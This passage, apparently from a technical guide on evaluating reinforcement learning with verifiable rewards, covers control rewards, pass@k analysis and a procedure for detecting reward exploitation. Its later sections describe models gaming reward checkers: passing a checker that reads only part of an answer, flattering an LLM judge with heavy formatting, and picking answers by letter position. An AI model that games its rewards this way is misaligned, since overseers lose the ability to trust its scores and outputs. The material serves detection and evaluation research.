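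Training in two phases fixed the switch that turns thinking on and off, but the models then often left out the requested answer line. The researchers counted empty reasoning with thinking on and missing answer lines with thinking off, so the two columns describe different outputs. Training only on examples with reasoning avoided both problems, but it did not teach the model to answer without reasoning.

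Across 15 training runs, the reasoning-only recipe led the two-phase recipe by an average of 6.9 points ($p = 0.0008$). The runs also used different versions of the data, and a test that allowed for this gave $p = 0.125$, though it had only 16 possible arrangements. Repeating the reasoning-only recipe with three random seeds gave scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, with the answer line missing from 10%, 41% and 3% of responses, respectively. The lowest-scoring run also omitted the answer line most often, so even a 7.7-point difference between runs may partly reflect formatting.

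Cheng and colleagues saw reasoning break in two ways. They started with 8B and 30B Qwen3 models that could already follow instructions; the 30B model has about 3B active parameters. They applied SFT, then preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses, and finally RLVR.

| Average benchmark score | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 69.5 | 74.4 |
| After SFT | 49.0 | 61.9 |
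| After preference training | 59.2 | 64.2 |
| After RLVR | 62.8 | 73.2 |

Cheng and colleagues removed the reasoning from a quarter of the 8B model's SFT examples to preserve its direct mode. After SFT, the model left the reasoning section empty in 64.5% of its responses to prompts from the training data. Only 2.7% of its benchmark responses hit the token limit, so unfinished outputs can't explain the 20.5-point drop in its score. The researchers attribute the drop to the missing reasoning, and the score did recover by about 10 points when the model began filling the section again after preference training.

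However, a model can leave the reasoning section empty and still reason in its answer. On one arithmetic problem, the 8B model closed the empty section and then worked through the solution in its answer. The benchmark asked for a bare letter, and its parser looked for one at the start of the answer, so some of the drop could come from answers that began with reasoning instead. Rescoring the saved answers with a parser that searches the whole text would show how much of the drop this explains.

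The 30B model had the opposite problem. After SFT, it often reached an answer and then kept reconsidering it until it ran out of tokens. On MMLU, 33.7% of its outputs hit the limit. Preference training cut this to 7.9%, and the score rose from 57.8% to 73.7%. Assuming every unfinished output was scored as wrong, accuracy on the finished ones fell from about 87% to 80%, so the increase in finished outputs is enough to account for the whole gain. The fall doesn't show that the model got worse, because the newly finished questions may have been harder.

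Preference training also rewarded longer answers, and the share of answers consisting of only a letter fell from 70% to 10%. On 84 questions about Hong Kong law, the 30B model's score fell from 75 correct answers to 65, and 29 of its responses no longer began with an option letter. Only 55 did, so the parser must have found the right letter in at least 10 of the others. It could have missed a correct answer in up to 19 responses, which is more than enough to explain the loss of 10.

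## Using control rewards to interpret a reinforcement-learning gain

Matched prompts and fair scoring can show that a model answers more questions correctly after RLVR, but not why. The reward may have taught the model which solutions work. However, RLVR also trains the model on thousands of its own answers, which might raise the score even if the reward were unrelated to correctness. To separate these causes, the evaluator trains another copy of the original model with a control reward, which carries less information than the correctness reward, and keeps everything else the same.

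### What a control reward leaves out

A format-only reward gives 1 to every response with an answer in the required place, correct or not. A random reward gives 1 or 0 by a coin toss. A deliberately wrong reward gives 1 only to incorrect answers. If the score rises as much with one of these controls as with the correctness reward, the evaluator can't credit the rise to the information that the control leaves out.

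Random rewards leave out the most information of any control reward. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that they carry no information about which responses are correct, so swapping the answer key for a different one would not change training. The proof holds only if every decision during training also ignores the key. An evaluator who trains eight models with random rewards and reports only the one with the best test score is using the key to choose that model.

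Deliberately wrong rewards can still carry information about the right answers. A reward of 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one contains the same information as the correct reward, with the values swapped. When Wu and colleagues trained a model with such a reward, its performance on new arithmetic problems collapsed. Shao and colleagues instead chose training questions that the original model usually got wrong and rewarded its most common wrong answer. They suggest that many of these answers are close to the right ones, so the reward still reinforces reasoning that is mostly sound.

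Each reward needs several training runs, because random rewards can produce a large gain in one run and little or none in another. Mao and colleagues trained one checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B eight times with random rewards. The checkpoint scored 13.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems before training, and four of the runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The average gain across all eight runs was 26.8 points, which implies that the other four ended close to the starting score on average.

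### Random rewards on a mathematics model

The best-known experiment with control rewards is in *Spurious Rewards*. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The right answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
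| Deliberately wrong | A common wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format only | Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

The random reward raised the score more than the format-only reward did, although it carries less information. The size of a gain therefore doesn't measure how much the model learned from the reward. Changing the probability of a random reward made little difference to the eventual gain, which was similar even when only one response in a thousand was rewarded.

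The 49.4% baseline is probably too low because of the chat template, so all five gains may be inflated. But the disputed baseline doesn't affect comparisons between the trained models, such as the 7.7-point lead of the model trained on correct answers over the one trained on coin tosses.

The pattern didn't extend to other model families. Shao and colleagues trained eight more models, and the Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random and deliberately wrong rewards. Both OLMo models improved significantly only with the correctness reward. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, improved clearly with every reward except the random one.

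Shao and colleagues looked for an existing behavior in the Qwen mathematics models that training could make more common. They found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right in 60.9% of those solutions and 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, the share of solutions with code rose to 95.6%.

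A prompt could produce much of the same effect. When Shao and colleagues made each response begin with a sentence about using Python, scores on MATH-500 changed without any training:

| Model | Usual start | Python start | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 60.4% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% | −19.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% | −21.6 |
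| OLMo-2-7B | 9.0% | 7.8% | −1.2 |

More code can't be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues also tested their rewards with a rule that any response containing Python code earned nothing. The format-only reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the deliberately wrong reward raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. They suggest that training also encouraged other useful behaviors, such as less repetition.

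### Why subtraction doesn't measure capability

Subtracting a control reward's gain from the correctness gain gives a different result for each control. The difference is 7.7 points for the random reward, 15.3 for the format-only reward and 5.0 for the deliberately wrong reward. Each figure estimates how much the score depends on choosing the correctness reward over that control in this set-up. They can't all be the gain in capability, and there is no good reason to pick one of them.

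The totals also don't show which questions each run fixed. On 500 questions, the run with the correctness reward gained about 145 correct answers, and the run with the random reward gained 107. If neither run lost any correct answers, the 107 questions could all be among the 145, and only about 38 would have needed the correctness reward. But the original model got 253 questions wrong, so the two runs could also have fixed entirely different questions, in which case all 145 would have needed the correctness reward.

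Both runs may fix the same question in different ways. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote more and more code. With the correctness reward, its use of code rose and then fell, while its solutions in ordinary language became more accurate. Subtracting one run's gain from the other's would cancel out a question that one model solved through a habit and the other through better mathematics.

Random rewards can also damage a model, as they seem to have done with some Llama models. Subtracting the control's negative gain then adds points to the estimate. A control's positive gain can be a capability gain under the definition used so far, if the model switches to a more effective method and also answers more new questions correctly. This is true even though a prompt could achieve much of the same gain. Shao and colleagues use a narrower definition in their 2026 abstract, where they state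 that the gains from random rewards don't reflect genuine capability improvements.

The evaluator should therefore publish the score of the model trained with each reward and compare these models on the same new questions. A paired test across several training runs can then show whether rewarding correct answers helped.

### Clipping

The random-reward gain could come from the training algorithm, from memorised test questions, or from the strength of the original model. These explanations have different consequences for an evaluator.

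Shao and colleagues propose that it comes from clipping, the cap that GRPO places on how far one batch of answers can change a token's probability. With random rewards, a token is equally likely to appear in a rewarded response or a penalised one, so without the cap the two effects cancel on average. The cap upsets this balance. Let $R$ be a token's new probability divided by its old one, and let $\varepsilon$ be the cap, which was 0.2 in these experiments. Once $R$ exceeds $1 + \varepsilon$, GRPO ignores updates that would raise it further but still applies those that lower it. The reverse happens below $1 - \varepsilon$. The average push on $R$ is then

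$$\begin{cases} +\mu & \text{if } R < 1 - \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1 - \varepsilon \le R \le 1 + \varepsilon \\ -\mu & \text{if } R > 1 + \varepsilon \end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is a positive number. A token with an old probability of 85% would have to reach 102% to trigger the downward push, which is impossible. A token at 2% triggers it at 2.4%. Likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely, so the model does more of what it already did. This helps only if its existing habits are good ones, as writing code is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

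When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards produced no reliable gain. That supports their explanation, but not conclusively. In some experiments they switched it off by changing the batch sizes, which also meant one-eighth as many weight updates. When they instead removed clipping from the code, results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs still reached high accuracy.

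Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject the explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive an upper limit on the clipping effect and conclude that it provides no useful learning signal under random rewards. They argue that clipping makes the model's responses more predictable, but not necessarily better.

### Memorised test questions

Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B recall answers it had already seen. To check for memorisation, they gave models only the first 60% of each question and counted how often the continuation reproduced the rest of the question word for word, and how often it contained the right answer.

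| First 60% of the question | Rest of question reproduced | Right answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

LiveMathBench is a set of 100 problems released after the Qwen2.5 models. A model that can complete half of MATH-500 but none of LiveMathBench has almost certainly seen much of MATH-500 before. An evaluator can run this test on any small model in a few minutes, and should do so before any reinforcement learning.

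The AIME competition results in *Spurious Rewards* fit this explanation. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correctness rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than all the models, correctness rewards clearly did better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. In Wu and colleagues' test, the model completed 20% of the 2024 problems and none from 2025. But this evidence is weak because each year has only 30 problems.

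Even if a model has seen a test, recall may not have caused a particular gain. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed, which simple recall of answers can't explain. A more direct check would be to divide MATH-500 into questions whose text the model can complete and those whose text it can't. If random rewards help only on the questions it can complete, memorisation is the likely cause. Less convincingly, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before RLVR and right afterwards, but the model could also have learned to solve them.

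To test the model on problems that could not have leaked, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time, with 300 more for testing. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards. With random rewards, it was unstable on problems with 5 steps, and the small improvements disappeared on problems with 10. They conclude that the model's strength can't be the explanation, because a strong model should also have benefited from random rewards on clean problems.

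That conclusion is too strong, because the arithmetic test differs from MATH-500 in more than cleanness. It contains no word problems, and a habit that helps with algebra may be useless for long calculations. The rewards were different too. Exact answers to these problems were so rare that Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for correct rewards:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a - b|,\, 1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a - b|}{|b| + \epsilon},\, 1\right)$$

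Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the right answer, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 8,586 and the model writes 8,590, the reward is about 0.5. Wu and colleagues report this reward for the test problems, so a rising curve shows that answers are getting closer, but not necessarily that more of them are right.

### The strength of the original model

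Chen and colleagues also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so they argue that contamination in Qwen's mathematics models can't be the whole explanation. They propose that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. This may explain why random rewards don't harm a strong model, but it doesn't explain as easily why they improve it.

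Mao and colleagues tested whether the quality of the sampled answers alone explained the difference. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from shortly afterwards, after it had begun training on a more selective mix of data. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. With answers from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With answers from the later checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7. The difference must therefore come partly from the model being trained.

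The test problems were newly generated, so memorised test questions can't explain these gains. But the gains were erratic across twelve checkpoints from the later stage of training. The average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints.

In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. One version of the prompt kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer after four hash signs. With this version, the best of 32 runs raised the score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, the score never rose above 23%.

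A model can't learn arithmetic from questions that contain none, but it could learn to work through a problem, stop on time and write the answer after the hash signs. That would raise its score if it had often failed at these things before. Mao and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of dormant capability, but accept that the model may have just learned a better way of producing answers. Counting unreadable answers before and after training would show how much of the gain comes from format.

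None of the three explanations covers all of the evidence. Contamination is a good explanation for part of the MATH-500 result, but random rewards can also work on new problems. An evaluator can use a random-reward control without choosing between the explanations, because under all three, the gain didn't come from feedback about correct answers.

### Answers newly reached or produced more reliably

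Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, can help show whether a correctness reward taught a model to solve new problems or made it more reliable on problems it already solved now and then. If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

In practice, the evaluator samples $n$ answers, counts the correct ones, $c$, and calculates the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain at least one correct answer:

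$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is $1 - 56/252$, or 78%. Putting the observed 20% into the first formula gives 67%, but this shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average.

In this invented test of 100 questions, training helps with one attempt but hurts with many:

| Invented questions | Original, success per attempt | Trained, success per attempt |
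|---|---|---|
| 40 easy | 90% | 95% |
| 40 medium | 10% | 50% |
| 20 hard | 2% | 0% |
| **pass@1, all questions** | 40.4% | 58.0% |
| **pass@64, all questions** | 94.5% | 80.0% |

The trained model gains 17.6 points with one attempt, mostly because it has become more reliable on the medium questions. But it no longer solves any of the hard ones, which the original model usually solved at least once in 64 attempts.

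Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on real models in *Reachability Is Not Realization*, using mathematics problems from the DART set. They call a question *realised* if the model's usual answer is correct, and *reachable* if at least one of a fixed number of sampled answers is correct. They used 200 samples per question for the first two rows below and 64 for the OLMo models.

| Original and training | Realised, before and after | Reachable, before and after |
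|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RLVR | 68.3% to 80.3% | 94.0% to 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, RLVR | 55.0% to 69.7% | 96.0% to 82.7% |
| OLMo, RLVR | 12.7% to 25.3% | 74.0% to 60.7% |
| OLMo, SFT on reasoning | 12.7% to 62.0% | 74.0% to 82.0% |

For the 7B model, RLVR added 12 points to the usual score but changed the number of reachable questions by only two out of 300. In all four clean comparisons of the 7B and 32B pairs, on DART and GSM8K, the original model could already reach every question that the trained model newly got right. Most of these were questions that the original often solved when sampled. When more than 35% of the original's samples were right but its usual answer was wrong, the trained model's usual answer was right 85% to 92% of the time.

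The 7B result is weaker evidence against new capability than it appears, because the original model could already reach 282 of the 300 DART questions and training could add only 18. The OLMo results are more informative because 39 of 150 questions were out of reach at first. SFT increased the number of reachable questions, while RLVR reduced it. Doubling the number of samples for the 32B pair didn't close its gap, so the loss wasn't just a result of drawing too few samples.

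Format also contributed to these gains. Li and colleagues tested GSM8K questions that the original model could answer correctly but usually didn't. The trained model got 46.4% of these right with its own prompt format and 19.2% with the original model's prompt. On DART, the figures were 28.2% and 14.1%. At least half of these correct answers therefore depended on the prompt.

"Reachable" means reachable within a certain number of attempts. If a model fails 200 times out of 200, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Guessing also inflates pass@k, especially on multiple-choice tests. A model guessing at random among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. Pass@k works better for problems with open answers, but even then the evaluator should read some of the successful solutions to check that they aren't lucky guesses.

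A high pass@k is also of little use to someone who doesn't know which answer is right. In Li and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B's usual answer was correct on 13.3% of GSM8K questions. At least one of eight samples was correct on 44.7%, but the most common answer among the eight was correct on only 18.7%. Training that makes a model reliably produce answers it could already reach is therefore a real improvement, even if it doesn't enable the model to solve new problems.

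### Formatting inside the model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for the same distinction in a model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and all of its GRPO checkpoints together, so each feature kept the same meaning throughout training.

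Only about ten features changed substantially. The features that grew stronger were active on arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX blocks, and breaks between paragraphs or steps. Those that weakened were active on the objects and units in a problem, and on connecting text. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the original model's activations as it wrote its answers, without changing any weights:

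| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Strict score | Answers in the required wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Original with added features | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| After GRPO | 17.5% | 53.3% |

Their lenient score, which ignores the wrapper, changed only modestly. According to the abstract, adding the features recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, though on these strict scores it recovers slightly more than all of it. Either way, most of the gain came from more readable answers. When Du and colleagues tested the model on a dataset it had not trained on, the strict score again rose much more than the lenient one. A gain that transfers to another benchmark can therefore still be mostly a format gain if both benchmarks reward the same format.

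Du and colleagues also sampled answers from the original Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 29 GSM8K questions that it had got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model had a pass@1 of 23.5% and a pass@8 of 78% on these questions, and solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. This is strong evidence that training mostly made existing solutions more likely, although with only 29 questions, up to about 10% of such questions could still have become solvable only through training.

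Longer training may also have improved the answers. Du and colleagues trained the 1.5B model for another 2,000 steps after its score seemed to level off, and the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The published percentages suggest a test of 120 questions, which would make this a gain of 13 questions, or about 1.8 standard errors in an unpaired comparison. That is suggestive but not significant at the 0.05 level, and a paired test would need the result for each question. After the extra steps, 98.3% of the answers were in the wrapper and the strict and lenient scores were equal. An evaluator who stopped at the apparent plateau would have seen mostly the format gain and missed this possible improvement.

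## Detecting reward exploitation

A control reward can show whether a gain depended on feedback about correct answers, but not whether the correctness reward also accepts wrong ones. If it does, the model can increase its reward by writing more of those wrong answers. They will look like improvements when measured by the reward, so the evaluator needs a second measure of correctness to find them.

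### When the reward rises and correctness falls

Training maximises a proxy, which is the score that the reward program gives. The evaluator cares about the true reward, here the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Let $J(\pi)$ be a model's average proxy reward and $J^*(\pi)$ its average true reward. In a definition that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022, a proxy is hackable if there are two models, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

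$$J(\pi') > J(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi') < J^*(\pi)$$

Reward exploitation, or reward hacking, happens when training moves a model from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* applies the definition to any two checkpoints of one training run, not just the first and last, so a run can contain exploitation even if the final model is better than the original.

Many published cases are milder, with the proxy rising while the true reward stays flat. Training hasn't made the model worse in these cases, but the proxy gain still doesn't reflect an improvement.

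Suppose the reward program accepts a share $p$ of the model's answers, including all the correct ones, and a share $q$ of the accepted answers are wrong. The share of correct answers is then $p(1-q)$. If $\dot{p}$ and $\dot{q}$ are the rates at which the two shares change, correctness falls whenever

$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is the correctness gained as the program accepts more answers. The balance can change during a run. In simulations without a language model, correctness rose throughout when wrong answers initially made up 10% of those accepted, and fell throughout when they made up 50%. At 30%, it rose and then fell, so an evaluator who tested only an early checkpoint would have seen a real improvement but missed the later decline.

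This pattern occurs partly because correct answers and accepted wrong answers earn the same reward. As accepted wrong answers become more common, they contribute more to each update, which can make them more common still.

### Format learning and noisy rewards

Format learning raises the reward because the scoring program rejects fewer correct answers, while exploitation raises it because the program accepts more wrong ones.

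One reward in a small open experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K required the correct answer inside a tag. During training, the share of responses that earned the reward rose from 10.0% to 27.0%, and the share with a tag rose from 41.7% to 89.0%. Accuracy measured from the last number in each response rose only from 26.5% to 28.2%. The answers that earned the reward were correct, but the model had mostly learned to put answers in the tag.

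Another reward required only the tag. Format compliance rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. If the aim was to improve mathematics, this result meets the strict definition of exploitation. However, a format-only reward raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so such rewards don't always lead to exploitation. Each result from the 0.5B model comes from a single training run on 100 problems.

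After 20 steps, 96.8% of responses had the tag and accuracy had already fallen to 6.0%. Because nearly every response earned the same reward, the GRPO advantages were close to zero and could do almost nothing to restore accuracy.

A noisy reward is different again, because its mistakes don't depend on what the model writes. Suppose it accepts any wrong answer with probability $\alpha$ and rejects any correct one with probability $\beta$. Then

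$$J = \alpha + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\,J^*$$

As long as the error rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ sum to less than 1, the proxy and the true reward rise and fall together. If both rates are 10%, an improvement from 30% to 60% correct would appear in the proxy as a rise from 34% to 58%. Such noise can slow learning, but on average it can't reward a model for getting worse. An error becomes exploitable when it depends on something the model can change, such as its style.

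Grading the same stored responses several times helps tell these apart. Random errors change from one grading to the next. Identical grades rule out that kind of noise, though they don't prove the grades are right.

### Why training curves can hide it

In many RLVR programs, a single function extracts the answer, issues the reward and reports the accuracy, so the accuracy curve is the same as the reward curve. If the function accepts a wrong answer, both go up.

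Logging more of the training run isn't enough to detect reward exploitation. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that the full record of prompts, responses, rewards and gradients would be the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were wrong, because training never uses the true labels. An alarm based only on that record would go off equally often in both cases.

The proof assumes that nobody adds outside information about correctness. A person who reads the responses adds such information, and an odd-looking curve can be a good reason to read them.

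### The detection procedure

1. Before training, choose a measure of correctness that the reward doesn't use. This could be a stricter program or human readers. A second extractor is enough only if the first extractor is the suspected flaw.
2. Save checkpoints throughout training. Score them all with both measures, using the same new questions and the same decoding settings.
3. Plot both curves. If the reward has several parts, plot each part separately.
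4. Where the curves part, read the responses that the reward accepts and the independent measure rejects.
5. On multiple-choice tests, shuffle the answer positions and count how often the model picks each letter.
6. Close the suspected flaw and test again.

Decoding matters in the second step because it can change a score more than training does. The untrained 0.5B model scored about 44% on GSM8K when it always chose the most probable token and 26.5% when it sampled. If an evaluator switched between the two methods partway through a plot, the difference would look like a large change in ability.

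The third step needs a rule for deciding when the curves have diverged. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct every 10 training steps, collecting two answers to each of 100 questions. A language model judge issued the reward, and a separate program checked correctness without affecting training. They counted wrong answers that followed a known exploit pattern and that the judge accepted. They dated the start of exploitation to when the share of such answers following one pattern was at least 5 percentage points above its starting value at two tests in a row.

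Measuring the rise from the start keeps the judge's ordinary mistakes from counting as exploitation. Without a list of known patterns, an evaluator would have to count every wrong answer that the judge accepts, and a 5-point threshold may then be too low. If such answers made up a steady 20% of the total, the difference between two tests of 200 answers would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, so false alarms would be common.

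Plotting the parts separately matters because a combined reward can fail even when each part is accurate. If a correct answer earns 1 and a short answer earns another 1, a model that writes long solutions and gets 70% right averages 0.70, while one that makes short guesses and gets 5% right averages 1.05.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, found this failure in several Qwen and Llama models. Qwen3-4B had a pass@4 of 0.220 when trained on the sum of a correctness reward and a brevity reward, and 0.581 when trained with their method, which rewards brevity only if the answer is correct. Both figures come from trained models, so they don't show how far the first model's score fell during training. Reducing the weight on brevity delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

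Combining rewards doesn't always cause this. In the GSM8K experiment, when accuracy had 70% of the reward weight and the tag had 30%, format compliance rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and last-number accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325. Writing a tag doesn't interfere with solving the problem, whereas a short length limit can.

### A checker that reads only part of the answer

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* provides the clearest example of the two curves parting. Qwen2-0.5B had to transform a string of digits according to given rules, and the reward program checked only the end of the result. Each prompt also contained a hint that was right at the end and wrong elsewhere. These are the results on new test prompts, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds:

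| Qwen2-0.5B | Accepted by the reward program | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| After GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| After GRPO, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| After GRPO, a quarter of accepted answers audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five runs. The acceptance rates in the first column would look excellent on their own, and they are almost the same in all three trained versions, although correctness differs by up to 95 points between them.

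Each audit checked the whole answer, and training then made the accepted answers that failed less likely. The version with fewer audits needed only about 72 per run, so a modest number of reliable labels can make a large difference.

The researchers had planted the exploit by including examples of it in the fine-tuning data. The experiment therefore shows how quickly GRPO can make a model use an existing exploit more often, but not how often a model would find one unaided. The task was also artificial, and the audits were always right, whereas human readers would make mistakes.

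### When a held-out benchmark shares the flaw

Those test prompts were new to the model, and the reward program still reported a 30-point gain on them. If the scoring has the same flaw as the reward, new questions can't reveal an exploit that works on any question.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes a case in which nobody had planted an exploit. Its 16 training runs covered four models and four reward mixtures. One run used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with GPT-4o judging each answer against the reference. GPT-4o also judged the model's answers to SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training.

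For about 400 steps, nothing unusual happened. Then the judged accuracy on SimpleQA jumped from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps, and the score on HotpotQA jumped as well. Su checked 150 SimpleQA responses from the end of training by searching for the reference answer or its main words:

| SimpleQA, 150 questions | Judged correct | Contains the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 5.3% | 8.0% |
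| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA reward only | 31.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed rewards | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA reward only | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The judged score is nearly six times the original model's, but the share of answers containing the reference answer is roughly unchanged. Of the 47 answers that GPT-4o accepted, about 40 didn't contain the reference answer. The post doesn't explain why the judged accuracy is 31.3% on this set when the training curve reached about 95%.

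Searching responses for the reference answer is a crude measure. It misses correct answers that are worded differently and accepts responses that mention the right name but give a different answer. Unlike the judge, though, it doesn't favor a particular style, and its errors could explain the gap only if it missed dozens of correct answers from one model alone.

The trained model's responses were longer and much more heavily formatted than those from the other runs, and GPT-4o consistently gave them higher scores. When GPT-4o graded the same SimpleQA responses five times, the score averaged 33.1% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so random grading errors can't explain the result.

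Su also asked GPT-4o to add structure to other models' responses without changing their answers. This raised the original Qwen3-4B's judged score on SimpleQA from 5.3% to 17.3%. The post doesn't show how many of the rewritten responses contained the reference answer, so GPT-4o may have corrected a few of them.

### When the flaw is in the questions

Reading accepted answers won't find every problem, because a reward can score every training answer correctly and still reinforce the wrong behavior. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned GSM8K problems into four-option questions and always put the correct answer at A. They used GRPO to train ten models with 0.5B to 14B parameters, with three random seeds. They also trained a control version of each model on the same questions with shuffled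 options.

The test had 135 new questions with shuffled options. The control version of Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67% right and chose A 33% of the time. The version trained with every answer at A got about 26% right and chose A 99% of the time. A held-out test with every answer at A would have had the same flaw as the training data, and that model would have scored close to 99% on it.

Llama-3.1-8B was also badly affected, with an accuracy of 31% instead of 82%. Larger Qwen2.5 models kept most of their accuracy, but size alone doesn't explain the difference, since some of them are smaller than Llama-3.1-8B.

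In 29% of the affected 1.5B model's responses and 19% of the 3B Qwen model's, the reasoning ended with the correct number but the selected option was wrong, so the low scores don't mean that the models had forgotten how to solve the problems. When GPT-4.1-mini judged the reasoning instead, the figures were 43% and 66%. The mismatch is real, but its size depends heavily on how it is measured.

Changing an option's letter while keeping its text the same tests whether a model chooses by letter or by content. Mishra and colleagues asked the affected 1.5B model a career question with one plainly harmful option. The model chose that option in 84% of 50 samples when it was labeled A and never when it was labeled B. The untrained model chose it in 4% of samples as A and 0% as B. This was only one question, but the result rules out a general preference for the harmful option.

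They then trained the affected models for another 200 steps with shuffled answer options. Some recovered, but two of the three 1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of 50 MMLU questions. An evaluator should therefore also count how often a model chooses each letter on a test from another subject before concluding that a repair has worked.

### Testing again with the flaw closed

Once the evaluator suspects a particular flaw, the easiest test is to remove whatever the exploit relies on from stored responses without changing the answers, then rescore the responses.

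Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, did this for a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution rather than just the final answer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME competition, using a 1.5B process reward model for the reward. On the 2025 problems, the original model's average reward was 0.246 and the trained model's was 0.641. After the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the reward fell to 0.472:

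$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

43% of the reward gain depended on the wording. Accuracy on the training problems never rose above about 4%, so the other 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning. The reward model may have been scoring responses higher for some other feature that rephrasing didn't remove.

Tiwari and colleagues don't report the effect of rephrasing the original model's solutions, which would show how much of the drop comes from rephrasing itself. In a separate test with a larger reward model from the same family, rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the reward by only 0.02 on average, so a large general effect is unlikely. This result also shows why testing a reward model only on ordinary solutions isn't enough, since training can lead the policy to write solutions that those tests never covered. They also don't report a comparison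 between random seeds.

Another reward model failed in a different way because it penalised mistakes but didn't require progress. Its reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy fell to 0%, and the trained model stopped doing any mathematics. Rephrasing would be little help in detecting this, but reading a few responses would reveal it at once.

The evaluator can also fix the flaw in the reward program and repeat the training. If the independent score now improves, the flaw was probably limiting it. If the reward still rises but the independent score does not, there may be another flaw. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs after blocking the pattern that the model had exploited first. In both, the model exploited a different pattern instead, starting only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

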